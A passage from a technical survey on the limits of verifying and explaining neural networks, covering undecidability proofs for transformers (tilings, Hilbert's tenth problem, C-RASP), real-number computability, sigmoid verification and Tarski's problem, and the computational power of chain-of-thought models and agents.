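| D | 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0 | 4/16 − 2/16 − 1/16 = 1/16 |
| Final value | 1/36 − 0 = 1/36 | 1/16 − 1/16 = 0 |
| Answer | accept | reject |

The test is exact because A and B are whole numbers. If the equation fails, its two sides differ by at least 1, so D is at least 1/(n + 1)² in size and the final value cannot be positive.

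This transformer accepts infinitely many texts, including those with 17 a's and 12 b's. If the equation is A² − 2B² = 3 instead, the corresponding transformer accepts nothing, because a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, and no combination of these remainders satisfies the equation. Running the transformer on more texts would never prove that it accepts nothing. Tests can also wrongly suggest that a transformer accepts nothing. A transformer that requires A² − 61B² = 1 and at least one b rejects every text shorter than about two billion tokens. The shortest texts it accepts have 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's.

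### Hilbert's tenth problem

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients whose solutions must also be integers. The tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list was to find a procedure that determines whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The result also holds when the unknowns cannot be negative, which is the case for token counts.

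The example above generalises to every Diophantine equation. An algorithm can assign a token to each unknown and build a transformer that accepts a text exactly when the token counts solve the equation. The transformer therefore accepts some text if and only if the equation has a solution. An algorithm that decided emptiness for all these transformers would give us Hilbert's procedure, which cannot exist, so emptiness is undecidable.

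Two attention layers are enough even for equations with high powers, because every Diophantine equation can be split into equations whose terms each multiply at most two unknowns. For example, x³ = y² + 2 is equivalent to the pair u = x² and ux = y² + 2. The new unknown u gets its own token, and the transformer tests both equations in parallel. It accepts a text with 3 x's, 5 y's and 9 u's, because 9 = 3² and 9 × 3 = 5² + 2.

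The argument also applies to explanations based on an actual feature of the text. Suppose the vocabulary contains another token, c, that does not appear in the equation, and the proposed explanation is that the presence of c is enough to make the transformer reject a text. If the equation has a solution, adding c to a text that solves it gives a counterexample. If it has none, the transformer rejects every text, so the explanation is true even though c does not cause the rejection. Checking whether c is a sufficient reason is therefore as hard as deciding whether the equation has a solution.

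A complete and correct explanation of a transformer can still leave a simple global question about it unanswered. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also prove a converse for hard attention. An algorithm can translate any transformer with hard attention and no positional encoding into a formula of polynomial inequalities between token counts, joined by "and" and "or". The formula describes the transformer's behaviour exactly on every input, which is more than interpretability researchers can usually hope for. But deciding whether any text satisfies the formula is the same undecidable problem as before.

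With a single hard-attention layer and no positional encoding, the inequalities are all linear, and an algorithm can decide whether they have a solution. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues left open whether emptiness is decidable for one layer of softmax attention, and *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) still cites them as leaving it open.

They also trained softmax transformers to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The training set had 500,000 texts of up to 500 tokens. The best models were at least 99% accurate on new texts of the same lengths and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. So training can produce transformers that approximate non-linear conditions on counts. But a model that makes mistakes on texts of 1,000 tokens does not meet the requirement of the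 undecidability proof, which needs transformers that test equations exactly at every length.

### Programs in C-RASP

The third proof concerns a programming language that people can read. C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, describes computations that transformers can carry out. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, which it evaluates at every position of a text. A rule may count how many positions so far satisfy some condition, compare sums and differences of such counts, or combine earlier rules with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a program can recognise correctly nested brackets with three conditions:

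- V is true at a position if there have been more closing than opening brackets so far.
- E is true if the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far are equal.
- The program accepts a text if E is true at the end and V has never been true.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows that transformers can express every function that a C-RASP program defines. In an idealised model of training, they also learn these functions from short texts well enough to handle longer ones. C-RASP is therefore well suited to writing explanations. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a C-RASP program as an "interpretable surrogate model", a readable stand-in for a transformer.

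Even so, no algorithm can decide whether a given C-RASP program accepts any text, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. Their proof also uses Hilbert's tenth problem, but it needs a different way to multiply, because C-RASP can only add and subtract counts. It uses the order of the tokens instead. To express 3 × 2 = 6, the text is

xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

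The example string, where spaces are only for readability, has three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks that the blocks come in the right order and makes two comparisons. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. These comparisons force every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the total number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's.

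Any Diophantine equation breaks down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. Yang and colleagues write a section of text for each step, put a separator between sections, and require each unknown to have the same count in every section. The resulting program accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution. The program needs to nest counts only two deep, which means it counts positions where a condition on other counts holds.

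Yang and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can compute, from the size of two C-RASP programs, a length N such that any two inequivalent programs of that size disagree on some text of at most N tokens. If one could, running both programs on all texts up to that length would determine whether they are equivalent, and comparing a program with one that rejects everything would decide emptiness, which is undecidable. A tester who compares two programs on longer and longer texts therefore has no general rule for when to stop. Such a rule exists for some restricted versions of C-RASP, and Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the texts it has to consider are highly repetitive and have short descriptions.

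### What the proofs assume

| Proof | Attention | Information about order | Precision needed | Problem it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Hard | Position codes | Logarithmic | Tiling |
| Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues | Uniform, as a case of softmax or hard | None | Logarithmic | Hilbert's tenth problem |
| Yang and colleagues | Softmax | Masking | Constant outside attention, logarithmic inside | Hilbert's tenth problem |

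Every proof needs texts of unlimited length and precision that grows with that length. The growth is slow, and in the case of C-RASP it happens only inside attention. Precision has to grow because all three constructions average over many positions, and changing a single token in a very long text has to change the average detectably. In the example with a's and b's, the transformer has to distinguish 0 from 1/(n + 1)², which it can't do with a fixed number of bits once n is large enough. Restricting attention can have a similar effect to fixing the precision. If each position may attend to only one other position, emptiness is decidable, although *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that it is EXPSPACE-complete.

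The proofs also construct each transformer's weights from a set of tiles or an equation, so they give no evidence that training produces transformers whose emptiness is hard to decide.

The results are stronger because they hold even for transformers that give only a single yes-or-no answer. Language models usually write many tokens and read them back as they go. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can carry out any algorithm this way, so questions about models that do this are at least as hard to decide as questions about transformers that give a single answer.

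### What a checker can still do

As Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out, their theorem rules out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete. Many methods that are automatic and sound but incomplete remain possible. For the counting transformers, the argument about remainders gives one such method. Given an equation, a checker can try every combination of remainders for each divisor from 2 to 100. If no combination satisfies the equation for at least one divisor, the checker reports that the transformer rejects every text. Otherwise, it reports that the test was inconclusive.

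This checker is sound and always finishes. It proves emptiness for the transformer for A² − 2B² = 3, and for infinitely many others, over texts of every length. It fails to prove emptiness for the transformer for A + 1 = 0, because that equation has a solution in remainders for every divisor, although no count can equal −1. A second test, on the signs of the terms, would catch this case.

A checker can also give up the guarantee that it always finishes. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and pass them to Kind 2, an existing verification tool that can prove that two programs accept the same texts or produce a text on which they differ. They used it to look for smaller equivalents of programs for 18 benchmark languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. A search procedure proposed candidates, and whenever Kind 2 found a text on which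 a candidate was wrong, the procedure added that text to its examples. For 15 of the languages, Kind 2 proved a candidate equivalent to the original on texts of every length, taking between 10 and 91 seconds in total.

The benchmark programs are small, and none of them came from a trained transformer. According to Jiang and colleagues, existing translations from transformers into C-RASP work only for a specific class of idealised transformers. If someone offers a C-RASP program as an explanation of a real model, Kind 2 may be able to settle questions about the program, but it cannot determine whether the program matches the model.

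Other tools work on the transformer's weights directly, usually for inputs of a fixed size. Most compute ranges of possible values layer by layer, like the range checker described earlier. Softmax makes this difficult because every attention weight depends on all the scores. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve one part of the problem exactly. Given a range for each score, they compute the largest and smallest possible values of the weighted average. They prove that at these extremes every score is at one end of its range. Sorting the positions by the values being averaged leaves only about as many combinations to check as there are positions, so 100 positions require roughly 100 checks instead of 2^100.

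They also prove that no sound method can get tighter bounds from the ranges alone. A checker that uses only ranges ignores connections between scores, so it can still miss true claims, as the earlier range checker did for the network g. For example, if two scores are always equal, their positions always get equal weights, but the checker has to allow for unequal weights.

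## Do exact real numbers add limits of their own?

A question about a network with a single input can be undecidable if the input or one of the weights is a real number that an algorithm can only approximate. This limit comes from the unbounded number of digits, not from the length of a text or a computation. Such limits mostly disappear when an algorithm can read the numbers exactly, as it can read the weights in a file. They remain for claims about how well a network matches measured quantities. For networks with sigmoid units, a separate question about exact real numbers was still open in 2023.

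### Testing whether a number is zero

An algorithm cannot read all the digits of a real number x. In the standard model, which goes back to Turing, it can instead obtain, for any k, a rational number q_k within 2^−k of x.

Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether x = 0. If x is 0 and every q_k is 0, the algorithm must answer "yes" after finitely many steps, so it reads no approximations beyond some q_m. But the number 2^−m can have the same approximations up to q_m, because 0 lies within 2^−k of 2^−m for every k up to m. The algorithm would therefore also answer "yes" for 2^−m, which is wrong.

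No algorithm can decide whether a real number is 0, even when it is given a program that produces the number's approximations. Take any Turing machine, and let the approximation q_k be 0 if the machine has not halted within k steps and 2^−t if it halted at step t. The number being approximated is 0 exactly when the machine never halts, so deciding whether it is 0 would solve the halting problem.

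As with halting, only one of the two answers can be confirmed. If x is not 0, some q_k will be larger than 2^−k in absolute value, which proves that x is not 0. But no approximation can prove that x is 0.

This matters for the explanation that a feature has no effect. Add a weight w to the earlier three-input example, so that the network computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 + w·x3) for real inputs between 0 and 1. The explanation "x3 has no effect" is true exactly when w = 0, so no algorithm can check it from approximations to w. A claim with a tolerance is easier to check. Given w to within 0.0025, an algorithm can always correctly report either that x3 changes the output by at most 0.01 or that it can change the output by more than 0.005. When both are true, it may report either one.

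The same reasoning shows that every function an algorithm can compute from approximations is continuous. If a classifier's inputs form a connected region and it uses at least two labels, its output must jump from one label to another somewhere, so it isn't continuous. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that no algorithm computes such a classifier correctly on every input. The problem goes away if there is a gap between the classes. If one class is the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other is the numbers between 2 and 3, comparing a good enough approximation with 1.5 always gives the right label.

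Boche and colleagues also ask whether a program could at least warn users when its answer is wrong. On a connected region, no algorithm can decide for every input whether an approximate answer is within a given error, unless the answer is within that error on all of the inputs or none of them. A program can still confirm some of its correct answers. For the sign function, which jumps at 0, it can confirm its answer on any input that is clearly positive or clearly negative.

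### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, found a similar obstacle in image reconstruction. A medical scanner takes measurements y = Ax of an unknown image x, where A is a table of numbers describing the scanner. There are usually fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the data. Standard methods choose among them by minimising a quantity such as the sum of the absolute values of the image's entries, which favours images with few non-zero entries.

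A case with two unknowns and one measurement shows what can go wrong. The task is to minimise |x1| + |x2| subject to a·x1 + b·x2 = y, where a and b are close to 1. The only solution is (y/a, 0) if a is larger than b, and (0, y/b) if b is larger. Either way, there is a network with no hidden layers that gives the exact answer.

Suppose a training algorithm has to produce that network from approximations to a and b, and every approximation it reads is 1. It eventually stops and outputs a network, which gives some answer for y = 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.4 apart, so this answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them. The approximations the algorithm read would still be valid if a or b were very slightly larger, and such an increase can put the correct solution almost exactly at that point. Picking one of the two points at random would be right only half the time.

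The theorem covers three widely used reconstruction methods. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives its exact form. For any whole numbers K ≥ 3 and L ≥ 1, there is a class of problems for which accurate networks exist, but:

- no algorithm can produce networks accurate to K digits for the whole class, and a randomised algorithm cannot do so with a probability above 1/2;
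- an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but any algorithm that does so sometimes needs an arbitrarily large amount of training data;
- an algorithm can reach K − 2 digits using only L pieces of training data.

The problems are well-conditioned by the usual measures of sensitivity to small changes, so the theorem does not depend on choosing unusually sensitive ones. Colbrook and colleagues point out in the preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* that the theorem holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem. The example with a and b suggests why, since the algorithm there lacks information about which number is larger, and extra computing power can't supply it.

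An experiment with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples showed the effect. In the hardest of three classes to approximate, two kinds of network had errors of about 0.30 and 0.26, and these barely changed when the precision of the data improved from 2^−10 to 2^−30. In a class where the theory puts the barrier at a finer level of accuracy, the errors were about 0.000003 and 0.0000015.

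Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm can build accurate and stable networks. Roughly, two different images with few non-zero entries must not produce nearly the same measurements. When this holds, their algorithm builds networks whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level that depends on the noise and the image. Many scanning set-ups in magnetic resonance imaging meet the condition with high probability. The theorem therefore rules out a training method that works for every problem in certain classes, but it does not rule out reliable image reconstruction in general.

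### Uncertainty intervals

The theorem is about building a network, while most explanations are of a network that already exists. But some methods explain a network's reliability by training further networks. *Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that gives a lower and an upper bound for each output of a trained network. The distance between the bounds is an uncertainty score, so a wide interval is a reason not to rely on the output.

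Mathematicians later proved that, for some classes of training data, no algorithm can compute the best such pair of bounds. Even a randomised algorithm cannot get within a certain fixed error for every data set in the class. This remains true if the algorithm is given a trained network that already fits the data as well as possible.

The difficulty again is testing whether a number is zero. Suppose the training data contain two different images, with measurements y1 and y2. If y1 = y2, the measurement can't determine which image is correct, and the interval should include both. If y1 and y2 differ even slightly, a network can map each to its own image, and the best interval at each has zero width. An algorithm that reads only approximations can't always tell these cases apart. It may therefore report no uncertainty when there is a lot, or the reverse, and it has no general way to detect which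 mistake it has made.

The proof concerns the best intervals, and merely valid ones are much easier to find. The method of Oala and colleagues builds bounds that always contain the trained network's output, but the width of those bounds can still be misleading about whether the output is right.

### Transparency as computability

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, use the same theory to study algorithmic transparency, the legal idea that the factors behind an automated decision must be visible to lawmakers, operators, users and the people it affects. Under their narrower formal definition, an implementation on a digital computer is transparent if its result depends only on the input x and not on which approximations represent x.

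For example, a program that answers "positive" whenever q_1 is greater than 0 is not transparent. The sequences 0, 0, 0, … and 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … both represent the number 0, but the program answers "positive" only for the second.

Boche and colleagues prove that a function has a transparent implementation on a Turing machine if and only if an algorithm can compute the function from approximations. It follows that no transparent algorithm solves certain general image reconstruction problems of the kind described above. They contrast Turing machines with the idealised Blum–Shub–Smale machine, which stores real numbers exactly and compares them in a single step. Such a machine can solve one of these problems for real numbers, but it cannot compute square roots exactly, and physical noise may prevent anyone from building it.

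The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, which leaves out most of what people want from transparency. Boche and colleagues also show that running a trained ReLU network is computable, so such a network counts as transparent even if it has billions of weights and nobody understands it. They describe their condition as a minimum requirement.

Quantisation, which replaces real numbers with a discrete set such as multiples of 0.001, removes many of these obstacles. If the inputs also have a limited range, there are finitely many of them, so a table of answers can compute any classifier. Quantisation also helps with training. In their paper on classification, Boche and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can recover every network with real weights from samples of its behaviour, but that an algorithm can always find a network that exactly reproduces the samples when the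 weights are whole numbers.

Quantisation replaces the original problem with a different one. If the original function is not computable, then for a small enough allowed error, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the quantised version's answer is within that error of the original's. One can then prove facts about the quantised problem without knowing how far they apply to the original.

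### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

Some questions about real inputs are decidable. One is whether a ReLU network with rational weights maps some real input in a given range to an output in a given range. Once an algorithm has fixed which units pass their sums on and which output 0, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then check in polynomial time whether such an input exists for that pattern. A network with n units has at most 2^n patterns to try, so the problem is decidable. A pattern that works is a certificate for a "yes" answer, so the problem is in NP, and it is also NP-complete.

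Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = e^z/(e^z + 1). Their outputs are usually irrational, even when the weights are rational. An algorithm can approximate these outputs to any desired precision, but approximations alone can't show that an output exactly equals a given threshold.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this difficulty to a question in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical terms such as "for all". In the 1950s he asked whether this is still true if the statements may also use the exponential function, and the question was still open in 2023. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie have shown that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven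 statement in number theory, is true.

Isac and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. (Tanh resembles the sigmoid but has outputs between −1 and 1, and NLReLU(z) is the natural logarithm of ReLU(z) + 1.) To show that a positive answer would make verification decidable, the proof rewrites each unit as an equation. For instance, y = σ(z) becomes (e^z + 1)·y = e^z, which is the kind of statement Tarski asked about.

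The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials using only the network's functions. For x between 0 and 1, the proof uses the identity

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. With logarithms available, multiplication follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. A verification question can then encode any statement that Tarski's problem requires.

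Given this equivalence, a general method for verifying these networks would settle a problem that logicians have failed to solve for decades, but the equivalence does not show that verification is undecidable. The argument needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would still make verification decidable, but a negative answer might not make it undecidable. Verification is already known to be decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units.

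Allowing a small error makes the problem much easier. The question is then whether the output can reach −ε, for some small positive ε, instead of 0. Isac and colleagues note that this version is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. They also show how to reduce more complicated properties to whether one output can reach 0, by adding a few units for each part of the property.

### Which results apply to a network in a file?

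These limits depend on whether an algorithm receives a number exactly or only through approximations. The proof about testing for zero used only the rational numbers 0 and 2^−m, so the fact that a deployed network is a finite object with rational weights does not by itself rule them out.

The weights in a file are exact, so an algorithm can check whether w is 0. It can also calculate the exact output of a ReLU network with rational weights on any rational input. The results about zero tests and classifiers therefore do not prevent anyone from checking such a network's output on a stored input, even if the input lies on the boundary between two classes.

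Whether the results about image reconstruction and uncertainty intervals apply depends on what the claim is about. If the stored values of a and b define the problem, an algorithm can compare them and build the right network. But a doctor wants to know about the patient, and the stored values only approximate the scanner's true behaviour. More computation on the same file can't show whether two measurements stored as equal were really equal. The theorems therefore still limit claims that a reconstruction is accurate or that an uncertainty score is correct.

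The objection does not apply to Isac and colleagues' result, because it already assumes rational weights. However, the result assumes that the network computes the sigmoid exactly, whereas real hardware rounds every value to a fixed number of bits.

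## Do finite precision and bounded input make everything checkable?

A common reply to the undecidability proofs is that real networks are finite. A deployed language model has a fixed vocabulary, reads a limited number of tokens at once, and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If it gives a single answer to each text, an algorithm can run it on every text within its limit and record the answers, so every question about those answers is decidable.

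With finite precision and bounded input, a claim about a model's behavior on every text can in principle be checked by running the model on each one, but this is far too slow to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of full length. A computer that ran the model a million times a second would need about four years for all texts of three tokens and about 200,000 years for all texts of four. Checking such a claim is therefore practical only if a much faster method exists.

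### A limit on length

Sälzer and colleagues assumed texts of unlimited length in their tiling proof, but they also studied a version of the problem with a length limit. Given a transformer and a number n, the task is to decide whether the transformer accepts at least one text of at most n tokens. This is always decidable, but its complexity class depends on how n is encoded.

The problem's complexity depends on how the limit on text length is written, since one million takes a million tally marks but only seven decimal digits. With tally marks, an accepted text is no longer than the question, so it can serve as a certificate, and the problem is in NP. With digits, the text can be exponentially longer than the question, and the problem is in NEXPTIME. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete with tally marks and NEXPTIME-complete with digits if the transformers include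 the ones that check tilings.

The notation doesn't change the work involved and matters only because complexity theory compares an algorithm's running time with the length of the question. A language model with billions of weights is far larger than a text of 1,000 tokens, so NP is the more informative class here. Exhaustive search would mean trying 10^4,699 texts, but nobody has proved that this is necessary. If P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time method. The NEXPTIME result matters when the length limit is enormous compared with the size of the network.

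### A limit on precision

Fixed precision can make emptiness decidable even when texts have no maximum length. Sälzer and colleagues consider transformers that store every number in b bits and have position codes that repeat every p positions. They prove that if such a transformer accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, which includes b and p.

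The proof shortens a long accepted text by cutting pieces out of it. If the length of a piece is a multiple of p, the tokens after it keep the same position codes. Because b bits can represent only 2^b values, attention cannot reflect every difference between very long texts, and removing some pieces does not change the result. An algorithm therefore only has to consider texts up to the exponential limit, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

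The problem is still decidable with other position codes, because any code made of b-bit numbers must eventually repeat or stay at its largest value, but Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NEXPTIME-hard. They build transformers that accept only tilings of one particular size, which can be exponentially large. To reject longer texts, such a transformer needs different codes for exponentially many positions. A repeating code would need an exponentially long period, which would count towards the transformer's size, so the proof does not cover repeating codes. The number of bits must also grow with the tiling, so the proof does not show that the problem is hard for transformers that all use, say, 16-bit numbers.

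### Small transformers that count very far

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete when each position attends to only one other. Their proof requires neither positional encodings nor a growing number of bits. Each position attends to the one with the highest score, with ties going to either the first or the last. Information about order comes only from masking and the tie-breaking rule. They state that the result also holds for fixed precision, as long as the hardware always adds numbers in the same order.

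Their construction starts with a transformer that checks whether a text counts correctly, as this one does:

0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

The text contains the binary numbers from 0 to 15, each followed by a letter and a # sign. Each # attends to the previous # and checks that the number has increased by 1, which means that one digit has changed from 0 to 1, all digits after it from 1 to 0, and all digits before it are the same. Each letter attends to the previous letter and checks that the two are allowed to be neighbours. An accepted text has 16 blocks of six tokens, or 96 tokens. With 20-digit numbers it has about 23 million tokens, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

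If the count starts again at 0000 after reaching 1111, the text describes a grid, with one row for each complete count. The number before each letter gives its column. The transformer can find the letter directly above a given letter by attending to earlier positions with the same number and taking the last one. With N-digit numbers, it can therefore check a tiling that has 2^N columns and any number of rows. Such a tiling can record the run of a Turing machine that uses 2^N squares of tape.

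Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that uses its tape as a binary counter with 2^N digits and adds 1 until every digit is 1, which takes at least 2^(2^N) steps. The transformer accepts only a complete record of the run, so its shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^N) tokens. If N is 10, the counter has 1,024 digits and the text has more than 10^308 tokens, so nobody could discover by running this transformer that it accepts anything.

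A recurrent network with fixed precision would have to be exponentially larger to do the same. With D units of k bits each, it has at most 2^(kD) states. A run with at least that many tokens must return to an earlier state, and cutting out the tokens in between leaves a shorter text that the network also accepts. A transformer avoids this limit because it can attend to the whole text.

An algorithm that uses exponential memory can decide emptiness for these transformers. It first translates the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which expresses conditions such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer. A standard method then checks whether any text satisfies the formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete,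 so checking a claim that a simpler transformer matches a larger one is just as hard.

The exact complexity depends on how attention works. If every position can attend only to earlier positions and always picks the first when scores tie, emptiness is in NEXPTIME. Attention from a letter can then locate the top of its column but not the letter directly above it. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave fixed-precision softmax attention to future work, and the hardness proofs of Sälzer and colleagues also rely on hard attention. So neither paper proves that emptiness is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-precision transformers that use only softmax attention.

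### Hardness whether or not P equals NP

Problems that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. The proof uses a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem, but with a time limit.

Let D be a program that takes the text of a program p, of length n, and runs p on that text for up to 2^n steps. D outputs "no" if p outputs "yes" in that time, and "yes" otherwise. D always finishes in exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time program q always gave the same output as D. We can add unused instructions to q, which don't change its output, until its text is long enough that q finishes on it within 2^n steps. D's output on the text of q is then the opposite of q's, so q cannot exist.

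D therefore solves a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. This problem is in NEXPTIME, which is contained in EXPSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for any problem that is hard for either class would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for D's problem, which is impossible. This argument holds even if P equals NP, because NEXPTIME would then be no larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which still contains D's problem.

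Like other hardness results, these concern the worst case. The EXPSPACE proof relies on transformers that contain large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot contain such counters and may be easier to check.

### Models that read their own output

The results so far cover transformers that give a single answer, but most language models take the tokens they generate as further input, including intermediate steps known as a chain of thought. Many models also run inside agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools or store information. Are these systems finite in the same sense?

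*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* proves that softmax transformers can carry out any algorithm using a chain of thought. The proof is based on counter machines, which have a few counters that they can raise, lower and compare with 0. Each token the transformer writes stands for one step of the machine. The transformer finds the value of a counter by counting how often each kind of step has occurred.

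For example, a counter machine can test whether a text has an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2. The transformer writes the token s for each subtraction, and the remaining value is the number of a's minus twice the number of s's. With four a's, it writes s twice, reaches 0 and accepts the text. With three, it writes s twice, reaches −1 and rejects the text, because no rule applies to a negative number. For tasks that depend on the order of the input tokens, the proof also needs a special code for the distance between positions.

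Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that the number of tokens the simulation needs grows exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps, and that the precision it needs grows in proportion to those steps.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot carry out every algorithm, even with a chain of thought. For example, it cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. With fixed precision, the position codes repeat after some number C of positions. If the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 is long enough, adding C more copies of "+1" does not change the model's chain of thought or its answer, although the correct answer increases by C. This happens because either the new tokens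 get attention weights that round to 0, or the input contains so many similar tokens that the total used to calculate the weights overflows, and the rules of the model's arithmetic then set all the weights to 0. The details of the proof depend on this overflow rule, and real software may handle large totals differently.

### Do the two results conflict?

For each algorithm, the proof for softmax transformers uses one set of weights, stored in a fixed number of bits, for inputs of every length. Brösamle and Eckstein call it the only result they know of for "truly uniform" softmax transformers, meaning that the model stays the same as inputs get longer. Qiao and colleagues incorrectly describe the proof as building a different transformer for each maximum input length.

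The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about precision. In the softmax construction, the weights have fixed precision but the values calculated from them do not. The model also multiplies its attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the text so far.

Another theorem by Qiao and colleagues does not apply here, because the factor log n leaves the attention scores without a fixed bound. The theorem covers transformers with unlimited precision whose attention scores stay within fixed bounds. If such a transformer has L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes its final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, so the effect of a single token fades as the text grows.

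A deployed model has a fixed number of bits and a fixed context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that a proof in which precision or context grows describes a family of models rather than a single model, even if the weights stay the same. On this view, the softmax result does not show that any deployed model can carry out every algorithm.

A limit on what a model can compute does not make claims about it easy to check. The earlier counting transformers always finish, so they cannot carry out every algorithm, yet emptiness is undecidable for them. Models with low precision can also carry out very long computations. Brösamle and Eckstein construct softmax transformers whose depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps they must simulate. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.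 A small model can therefore compute for exponentially long before it answers, and predicting its answer to a single text is EXP-hard.

Training can also produce models that compute for a long time. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer transformer to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. At regular intervals, the model's earlier working was replaced with a summary. The training puzzles needed at most 4,096 tokens of working, but the model solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which needed 1 to 9 million tokens.

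### Agents with memory

Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent can carry out every algorithm, even if its transformers have fixed precision. The agent simulates a Turing machine and stores the machine's tape in external memory. In each round, one transformer checks whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, a simple tool copies the few symbols around the machine's current square, a second transformer computes the next step, and another tool writes the result back. The precision needed depends on the machine's number of states but not on the length of the input.

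This is consistent with the theorem about single transformers, because the second transformer reads only a short text, and the first reads the whole memory but only has to detect one marker. The memory provides the unlimited storage, and the transformers replace the finite table of rules.

| System | Weights and precision | What can grow | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer with chain of thought | Fixed weights, growing precision | Its own output, which it rereads | Every algorithm |
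| Transformer with chain of thought | Both fixed | Its own output, which it rereads | Not arithmetic of every length |
| Agent | Both fixed | External memory | Every algorithm |

Qiao and colleagues also compared single models with agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. On expressions with 30 operators, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate across the three models tested. This suggests that dividing a long calculation into steps helps, but expressions of this length cannot test a theorem about unlimited inputs.

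Cui and colleagues show that the power of a system with a fixed context window depends on how it manages its context:

- If the system reads a long input in pieces and replaces what it has read with a summary of fixed length, it is a finite automaton. It cannot, for example, check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same.
- Another system keeps its text in a queue. At each step the model reads the first few tokens, the system deletes the first one, and the model's next token goes to the end. The queue never becomes longer than the input, and the system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input's length.
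- If each step can add two tokens to the queue, it can grow without limit. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this kind of process can carry out every algorithm.

Emptiness is decidable for the summarising system, because an algorithm can examine every state of the automaton. It is undecidable for the queue that never grows, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. Like the tiling transformers, a Turing machine with memory proportional to its input can check whether a text records a complete, halting run of another Turing machine. Deciding whether the queue system accepts any text would therefore solve the halting problem. The system's weights, precision and context window are all fixed, and only the length of the input is unlimited.

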